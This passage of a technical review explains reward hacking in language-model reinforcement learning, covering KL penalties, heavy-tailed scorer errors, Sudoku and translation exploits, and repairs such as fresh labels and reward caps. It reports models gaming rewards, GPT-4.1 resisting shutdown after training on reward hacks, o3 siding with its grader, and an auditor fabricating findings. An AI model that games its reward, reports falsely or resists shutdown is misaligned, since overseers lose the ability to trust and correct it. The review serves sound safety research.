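$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

and the probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. It adds a multiplier λ to enforce the sum, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

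$$r(y) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1 \right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(y) and choosing the constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. The optimal policy multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Only the ratio of the reward r to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 can therefore be a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another.

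Suppose a base model can give three replies to a prompt. The good reply gets a reward of 0.6, the bland one gets 0.5, and the exploit, worthless text that fools the scorer, gets 1.0. The table shows how often the optimal policy would give each reply.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 23.1% |
| Bland | 0.5 | 9.9% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
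| Exploit | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.5% | 76.5% |

With β at 0.1, the good reply's weight is 0.90 × e⁶, or about 363. The bland reply's weight is 0.099 × e⁵, or 14.7, and the exploit's is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or 22.0. The exploit therefore has 5.5 percent of the total weight.

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the factor by which the exploit's probability grows relative to the good reply's, from about 55 to about 3,000. The exploit becomes more likely than the good reply when β falls below 0.059, so a modest change in β can determine whether the policy mostly writes good text or mostly games the reward. The average reward doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises from 0.62 to 0.91 when β is halved.

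### Chatbots that learned from recorded conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tested the penalty on chatbots that learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and earlier bots. Because the new bots could not try out replies during training, the researchers used Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring. These estimates are least reliable for words that rarely appear in the recordings, and always choosing the highest estimate favors words that the network has overrated. The penalty therefore had to keep the bots from relying on poor estimates as well as from producing unnatural language.

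The total reward combined seven measures with nearly equal weights. Five depended on the person: how positive their messages were, whether the messages became more positive, how many words they typed, how often they typed "ha", and how long the conversation lasted. The other two were the similarity between the bot's reply and the person's message, and whether the bot asked questions. A reply earned 0.5 each for a question word and a question mark, so the bot could earn the question reward whatever the person did.

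Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Adding the penalty made its sentences more plausible and its tone polite and cheerful, though its answers did not always make sense.

Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of up to 35. The three versions without the penalty scored between 10.6 and 11.9, and the three with it scored between 14.0 and 14.7, a statistically significant difference. The lowest-scoring method sampled candidate words from the base model and picked the one with the highest estimated reward. Drawing candidates from ordinary language was not enough, because the method still used faulty estimates to choose among them.

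Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate bot on each reward, keeping the penalty for all of them. One bot learned from people's up and down votes on individual replies.

| Reward | Total rating (out of 35) |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the person's messages | 15.40 |
| Questions asked by the bot | 14.71 |
| Words typed by the person | 13.70 |
| Sentiment that improves during the chat | 13.60 |
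| Length of the conversation | 13.57 |
| Up and down votes | 13.00 |
| Laughter | 12.98 |
| Similarity to the person's message | 12.43 |

The margins of error are between 1.4 and 1.9 points, so most of this ranking is uncertain. The sentiment reward may have come first because it scored people's responses, whereas Saleh and colleagues' version scored the bot's own words. The question reward came second, even though the bot without the penalty had exploited it in every turn. The reward based on votes did poorly, which the researchers attribute to people voting too rarely.

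In a footnote, the researchers report that the trained bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people than the base model did, but their quality ratings were no better. The researchers believe that their rewards do not cover everything that makes a conversation good. The penalty prevented most of the damage from gaming, but it could not turn these rewards into a good measure of conversation quality.

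### Happy stories and a reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* includes a simpler test with a ready-made sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. GPT-2 continued a short excerpt from a novel for 24 tokens, and the reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive.

Without a penalty, the policy wrote the same gibberish after different excerpts: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average score of 8.0, equivalent to 99.97 percent certainty that it was positive. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many words. The text became more varied and kept the same average score, but it was still gibberish because the bonus contains no information about which words belong together.

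With the penalty, the continuations were fluent but often sounded like reviews. After a tense scene in which a character rises to her feet, one continuation began, "I love this. I love this whole room." When the researchers compared this model with one trained on 5,000 human choices of the happiest continuation, labelers preferred the second model's text for 77 percent of the excerpts. The comparison somewhat favors the second model, because labelers from the same company supplied its training data. Still, the penalty evidently did not correct the mismatch between a positive product review and a happy story.

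The researchers also found that two runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the base model. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2 percent per step when the KL divergence was above the target and lowering it by up to 2 percent when it was below. For the sentiment model trained on human choices, the target was 10 nats. A larger distance allowed higher rewards but made the text less natural.

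A KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without making it text that people want. In one extreme case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward during a training run. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but according to the paper, the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still drew the model toward natural language. The model therefore stayed fluent while being optimized for the lowest human ratings. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

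### What closeness to the base model leaves open

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training with automatic answer checkers, shows formally that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. If the exploit in the three-reply example were a brilliant answer with the same base probability and reward, the optimal policy would give it the same probability, so a penalty strong enough to suppress rare exploits also suppresses rare improvements.

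The KL penalty also preserves the base model's faults. Suppose a base model gives a dull reply 90 percent of the time and a lively one 10 percent of the time, and the replies earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. If the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the optimal policy still gives the dull reply 86 percent of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces that to 14 percent, but the weaker penalty would make it easier for the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

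Some exploits incur only a small penalty because they change only a few words. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines a training method without an answer key, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. The model can earn the reward by making its final answers agree, whether or not they are right. The penalty then falls mainly on the few tokens of the answer, and is much smaller than it would be if the whole chain of reasoning changed. A stock compliment at the start of every reply would probably incur little penalty for the same reason.

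The penalty also does little to preserve variety. If the base model gave a reply 10 percent of the time, a policy that always gave that reply would be penalized only 2.3 nats, no matter how many other good replies it no longer gave. *ARMOR* (2026) warns that a policy under this kind of penalty can still collapse onto a few high-scoring patterns. Pang and colleagues found that models can keep gaming the reward even under a large penalty.

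### When rare texts have enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases a policy can earn an unlimited reward while staying almost identical to the base model. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of a text's true value and an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. As t grows, the chance of an error above t shrinks at least exponentially if the error distribution is light-tailed, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

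Consider a policy that copies the base model almost all the time but, with probability 1/t, outputs a text with an error of about t. This raises the average reward by about 1, because t × 1/t = 1. If the base model produces such texts with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{t} \log \frac{1/t}{q}$$

The table compares a heavy-tailed case, in which q is 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, in which q is e⁻ᵗ.

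| Size of the error, t | Share of such texts in the new policy | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.092 | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The gain in reward is the same in every row. With a light tail, achieving it requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat from the base model. With a heavy tail, the required divergence falls toward zero, so no fixed β can prevent the gain. Nearly all the policy's replies are still those of the base model, so their true value is no better than before.

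The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, the true value of the optimal policy's texts grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. But they consider independence unlikely in practice. High-error texts may tend to be bad, like the gibberish in the sentiment experiment. They think this could explain why earlier research found that too much optimization made texts worse, although the reward models they themselves tested seemed to have light tails.

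Those tests covered two open learned reward models. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts generated by a language model, and most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They then searched for sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could not cover every possible text, so it does not rule out rarer and larger errors.

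A reward with an upper limit avoids the heavy-tail problem. Many hand-designed rewards have one, including pass-or-fail checks, classifier probabilities and the share of a rubric's criteria that a reply meets. Li and colleagues' information-flow reward has no upper limit, but it would become enormous only for cosines extremely close to zero. But an upper limit does not prevent ordinary gaming. In the three-reply example, the exploit scored only 1.0 and still made up more than three-quarters of the outputs when the penalty was weak.

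The theorem also proves only that these harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

### How recent training uses the penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but many later projects omit it, especially when they train models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), a well-known variant of GRPO, drops the penalty, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, does the same. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) uses rule-based rewards and sets β, the penalty's coefficient, to zero. *DeepTool* (2026), a project on reasoning with software tools, includes the penalty in its formula but also sets β to zero, so a paper's formula does not always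 show whether the model was trained with a penalty.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the usual argument for dropping the penalty: it is too conservative for long chains of thought. A model that learns to reason at length has to write text that its base model would rarely produce. An answer checker is also harder to satisfy with gibberish than a sentiment classifier is, so projects that use one have less need for the penalty.

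Training without the penalty usually keeps PPO's limit on how far each update can move a probability. That limit is measured from the policy that generated the latest rollouts, not from the base model. If it lets a word's probability rise by 20 percent per round, ten rounds can multiply the probability by about six. The limit makes training steadier but still allows the policy to drift far from the base model.

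Such drift is not always harmful. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its smaller reasoning model's KL divergence from the starting point grew gradually during reinforcement learning, while scores for mathematics, instruction following and general quality improved. The best penalty strength also depends on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none, while other subjects need different strengths.

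*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty in long training runs. It suggests that the arguments for removing the penalty apply mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model already writes usable chains of thought, so it needs to move less from its starting point. In the paper's experiments, the penalty kept training stable and outputs diverse, but it could eventually dominate the loss, so that the policy almost stopped improving. To fix this, the frozen reference model was periodically replaced with a recent copy of the policy.

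*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar moving reference with a reward for shorter reasoning. If the policy changes too fast, it can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. A moving reference slows such changes but does not limit how far the policy can drift in total, because each new reference removes the penalty for earlier drift. A policy could therefore still reach an exploit in small steps.

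Penalties are also still used where quality is harder to check. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for peer review of scientific papers, uses a penalty with a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. In small experiments without a pretrained model, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO's errors increased during training without the penalty when the reward came only at the end. That penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the rollouts, so the result is more about stability than about keeping the model close to ordinary language.

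Staying close to the original model can also help preserve its earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a model before and after training, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much of its earlier ability it lost. This held for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A chatbot trained to sound cheerful could therefore lose unrelated skills even if it never gamed its reward.

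DeepSeek has also used KL divergence as a training goal in its own right. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it used GRPO to train separate experts in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to minimize its divergence from them. KL divergence can keep a policy near its base model, but here it pulls the policy toward models that reinforcement learning has already changed, so any reward gaming the experts had learned could pass to the final model.

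## Why a policy finds the faults in its reward

Each reinforcement learning update makes high-scoring texts more common, whether they are good or the scorer overrates them. Training therefore selects for scoring errors as well as quality, even if the policy has no information about how the score works.

### How selection concentrates errors

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect without any training. A program generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's replies is worthless but gets the top score, and all the others are scored correctly.

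| Number of replies, n | Chance that the winner is worthless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

This scorer is 99.9 percent accurate on ordinary replies, but it is wrong about most of the replies selected as the best of n once n reaches 1,000. Reinforcement learning has the same effect gradually. If each round of training doubles the odds of the worthless reply, its share rises from 0.1 percent to 51 percent in ten rounds. An error does no harm if the policy never samples a text that triggers it, but a run with a million rollouts would sample the worthless reply about a thousand times even if its probability never rose.

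Small, random errors matter too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a proxy that equals the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, a text with proxy score s has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, a text that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, half its score. A higher score still means better text on average, so this kind of noise cannot explain why quality often falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that the scorer fails on unfamiliar text. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

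*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the systematic part of the error with a simple formula:

$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$$

Here q is how acceptable the text is, s is a spurious feature that earns reward, and α measures how well the reward matches acceptability. With α at 0.7, a text with q = 0.5 and the full spurious feature (s = 1) earns 0.65. A text without the feature would need a q of 0.93 to earn as much. If the feature is a stock phrase, adding it is far easier than writing a better text.

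### Errors in the labels

Pang and colleagues traced the gaming of learned rewards to three causes: labeling errors, accidental correlations, and texts unlike those in the scorer's training data. To study each cause separately, they used Sudoku as a stand-in for text, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. The policy received the first 36 to 80 cells of a completed grid as a sequence of digits and had to write the rest. The reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the resulting grid was valid.

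To test the effect of labeling errors, the researchers trained the classifier on 500,000 grids labeled valid and 500,000 labeled invalid. They deliberately labeled 500 invalid grids as valid, 0.05 percent of the total, and made these the only grids in the dataset that ended in 7. This imitates annotators who misjudge one rare topic. The classifier was 99.3 percent accurate on new grids of the same kind, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it.

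A model trained by maximum likelihood on the grids labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, still completed 74.7 percent of its grids correctly. Reinforcement learning raised the reward above 0.8, but around 85 percent of the outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15 percent were valid. The maximum likelihood model produced grids like the mislabeled ones about as rarely as they appeared in the data, while the model trained with reinforcement learning produced them most of the time.

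### Accidental correlations

A scorer can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. In another Sudoku dataset, 99.9 percent of the invalid grids repeated a digit among the last nine digits, which a valid grid never does. The classifier trained on it was 99.9 percent accurate on new grids from the same source. During the first 1,500 training steps, the policy mostly avoided such repeats, but 92.8 percent of its grids without them were still invalid. These invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for valid grids, so solving the puzzle added almost nothing to the reward.

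Pang and colleagues found the same problem in translation from Chinese to English. Expert annotators had marked the most serious errors in existing translations, and the researchers trained a scorer to predict whether each word was free of errors. The annotators had marked no error in 98.3 percent of the ellipses ("..."). Those labels may well have been right, since a translator usually has a reason to use an ellipsis. But the scorer rewarded ellipses almost anywhere, and over three-quarters of the policy's translations came to contain one. The BLEU score was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 afterward.

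In another training run, the policy favored the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01 percent of the words in the annotated data and was used without error about 95 percent of the time. Where the reference translation said that 66 countries had reported evidence of Zika transmission, the policy wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". The policy in a further run overused "in accordance with". All these experiments included a KL penalty.

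### Unfamiliar texts

In the last Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. The policy's reward again rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10 percent of its grids were valid.

Real scorers have similar gaps. Pang and colleagues trained a summarizer with a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a group of articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so it had not learned how to judge shorter ones. After reinforcement learning, more than 90 percent of the summaries had at most two tokens. These summaries were useless, but the classifier's judgments were defensible, because a summary with almost no content has little that could contradict the articles.

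The researchers also trained a German–English translator on BLEURT, the learned metric that Ichihara and colleagues later used as a reward. The average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long inputs became more and more repetitive. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were more than 40 percent repeated three-token sequences. During reinforcement learning, long translations with that much repetition scored 42.7 on average, slightly higher than the 42.3 for those with little repetition.

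These experiments used small models and show that such failures can happen, but not how often. They also show that a scorer's high accuracy is weak evidence that it is safe to train on, because that accuracy applies only to texts that resemble the scorer's own data.

### Which causes apply to formulas

Labeling errors affect designed rewards that use a ready-made classifier, but not word counters, which have no training labels. For example, Lee and colleagues' forum classifier learned sentiment from "like" and "boo" marks, which measure sentiment only loosely.

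Formulas are just as prone to accidental correlations, which come from the designer's experience instead of a dataset. People who are interested in a conversation tend to ask questions, so a designer rewards question marks, and the bot repeats one question. Formulas also score texts that the designer never imagined, because they return a number for any string of words. The medical reward based on length and vocabulary gives its highest score to fifty different words in random order.

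Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied hand-written rewards directly, though in simulations of traffic, epidemics, diabetes treatment and a video game rather than in text. They sorted the faults into three types, all of which also occur in rewards for text:

- **Wrong weights:** the formula measures the right things but gives one of them too much or too little influence. OpenAI suspected a fault of this kind when user ratings weakened the influence of GPT-4o's main reward.
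- **Wrong measure:** the formula uses a poor substitute for the intended concept, as when emotional distance stands in for an appropriate tone.
- **Narrow scope:** the formula checks only part of what matters. The eight fields that rewarded the one-sentence fruit-fly abstract ignored whether it reported any findings.

### When a proxy is safe in theory

It would help to know which proxies no policy can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

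$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected rewards under the two scoring rules. If one rule is the proxy and the other is the true reward, some change of policy would then raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward.

Even a proxy that never ranks a worse reply above a better one can be hacked. Suppose a policy can give an excellent, an adequate or a bad reply, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A pass-or-fail proxy gives 1 to the excellent and adequate replies and 0 to the bad one.

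| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent 80% of the time, bad 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always adequate | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The second policy has a higher proxy reward than the first but a lower true reward. This can happen because a policy can choose among several replies at random. If each policy had to give one fixed reply, the proxy could score two policies equally but could never reverse their order.

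Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. For replies to a single prompt, the rankings are identical only if the proxy equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The problem remains even when the set is limited to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

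For a finite set of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave the same way. Such a proxy can sometimes leave out part of what matters. For example, if a robot must either clean or skip each of three equally important rooms, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Language models choose words by probability, so the stricter result is the relevant one.

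Under the theorem, a pair counts as hackable if even one harmful change is possible, however unlikely training is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a policy that games its reward but still ends up slightly better than the base policy.

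### How far optimization can go

Gao and colleagues measured how output quality changes as a policy is optimized further against a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the larger model. That score rose at first and then usually fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

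Two formulas fit the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the larger model's score is approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 replies. At d = 4 the gain has fallen to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

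Larger proxy models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The experiments cover only errors in learning the larger model's judgments, not differences between those judgments and what people want. The curves may look different for hand-written rewards, whose errors do not come from a shortage of data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. Removing the reward model does not remove the problem, because the preference data can contain the same misleading patterns.

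### Whether stronger models game more

A more capable policy might be better at finding loopholes. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine faulty rewards, mainly by training networks of very different sizes. With five of the rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these cases the drop was sudden.

In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars smoothly from a ramp onto a highway. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a correlation measured before training does not show that a reward is safe to optimize.

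Gao and colleagues got a different result for language models. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same distance from their initial policies. The gap between the proxy's score and the larger reward model's score was also nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so the evidence is weak. The 2024 work on direct methods even found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

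These findings are compatible if different exploits require different abilities. Any model can write longer replies, but stopping cars on a ramp takes a strategy that small networks did not find. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Whether gaming spreads to other tasks

A policy that exploits one reward might also behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's goblins, for example, also appeared outside the Nerdy personality. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of gaming in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple programs. The models then gamed new tasks, and GPT-4.1 also encouraged harmful acts and tried to avoid being shut down. Because the models imitated examples of gaming rather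 than discovering exploits through reinforcement learning, the result does not show that a flawed reward for length or cheerfulness would have the same effect.

Gaming could also spread if a model learned to work out what its grader rewards instead of learning separate tricks. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or another authority favored something else. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find this effect. The two models differ in many ways, so it is unclear which part of o3's training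 was responsible.

Varied training tasks may be one reason a policy finds the faults in its reward. A trick that works on a single task earns reward only when that task comes up, while a habit of guessing what the scorer wants can earn reward on any task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can therefore prevail even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking. If that is right, training on many different designed rewards could make each one harder to exploit but still encourage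 a general search for whatever scores well.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

The most direct repair is to have people label the policy's current outputs and retrain the scorer on those labels. Texts the old scorer overrated then become examples of what to avoid. Pang and colleagues consider this approach successful so far, if developers can collect enough good labels and repeat the process enough times.

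Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final score becomes

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, a single stage gives a score of 2.6 and four stages give 4.0. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up to d. It must fail at some point, since otherwise more stages would always help. Fresh labels also leave α unchanged, so they do not remove the loss from random noise.

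Simply collecting more labels of the old kind helps much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41 percent. In their experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, this curve fitted the results much better than growth in proportion to M or its square root, although log M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest scorer. A large model supplied the labels, and the researchers selected among sampled replies instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, so it does not cover labels collected on the policy's latest outputs.

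For a hand-designed reward, the equivalent is to read recent rollouts and then revise the formula or retrain its classifier. Retraining has to use new examples from the policy, since retraining on the original data did not fix Lee and colleagues' discriminator.

People can also misjudge texts, and a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. Annotators who share a preference will reward it in every round, so more rounds may strengthen a bias instead of correcting it.

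### Patching the formula

Designers more often add a rule against the exploit they have found, such as a penalty or a veto. The usual objection is that the policy will find another fault. For example, when Wang and colleagues penalized unmatched points, their critique writer began to repeat matching ones. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning "conduct" would also lead to another exploit, which might be harder to notice, but they did not test this.

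A patch can even fail to fix the fault it targets. The 2024 work on direct methods added a length correction to the training objective. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but over-optimization continued and may have become worse.

Still, a patch can be worthwhile if the remaining exploits are rarer or less harmful. In the best-of-n example, suppose a patch removes the exploit that appears once in 1,000 replies and leaves one that appears once in 100,000. With 1,000 replies to choose from, the chance that the selected reply is worthless falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. That chance would rise with more replies or longer training, so a patch that works in a short run may fail in a longer one.

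*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward cannot have a lower true reward than the reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but a policy can still exploit the proxy's remaining faults instead of increasing the true reward.

Changing what the scorer judges can work better than adding rules. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published by Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying a behavior they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

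The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This was harder to game, but they also had to include models with nothing to hide to keep false alarms low. In the best version, investigations of these models made up half of the training batch. That version scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 68.0.

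### Capping the reward

Another repair limits how much any text can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to transform a learned reward. They concluded that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their own method, Preference as Reward, centers the raw score r by subtracting a reference value c, then applies an S-shaped function:

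$$r_{\text{capped}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - c)}}$$

With c = 0, raw scores of 0, 2, 4 and 8 become 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. Going from 0 to 2 adds 0.38, while going from 2 to 8 adds only 0.12. The policy therefore gains most from improving poor texts and little from reaching extreme scores, which are often a sign of gaming. In PPO tests on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, this method consistently outperformed the other transformations.

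The cap does not change which text scores highest, so an exploit that beats every honest reply still does so afterward, only by less.

GRPO can also undo the cap when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two, capped scores of 0.98 and 0.9997 give the same advantages as the raw scores of 4 and 8. Dr. GRPO would preserve most of the cap's effect.

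## Whether a higher score means better text

Reinforcement learning usually raises the score it optimizes, so a higher score alone is not evidence of better text. A convincing experiment needs a measure that was not used as a reward, preferably ratings by people who don't know which model wrote each text. The raters should also judge text the model wrote before reinforcement learning, a comparison that Srinivasan and colleagues left out. Researchers should also train a copy of the model with a reward unrelated to quality, such as a random number. If that copy improves just as much, the content of the real reward does not explain the gain.

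### How well ROUGE tracks human ratings

Many of the tests look at rewards for similarity to a reference text. In 2016, Google refined its translation system with reinforcement learning, which raised its BLEU score but not its human ratings.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured how closely ROUGE and BLEU scores follow human judgment, using existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary from −1 to 1. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.27 for ROUGE-L and 0.31 for BLEU-4.

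The researchers counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was one of the best two of the five. Only 39 percent of the summaries that ROUGE-L classified as good met this standard, and ROUGE-L missed 57 percent of those that did. ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems, because averaging over many articles removes much of the error. Reinforcement learning, however, relies on the scores of single summaries.

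Random errors can also average out over many training updates. A more serious problem is that summaries with the highest human rating had about the same ROUGE-2 scores as those with lower ratings. A policy trained on ROUGE-2 therefore earns little extra reward for producing an excellent summary instead of a mediocre one.

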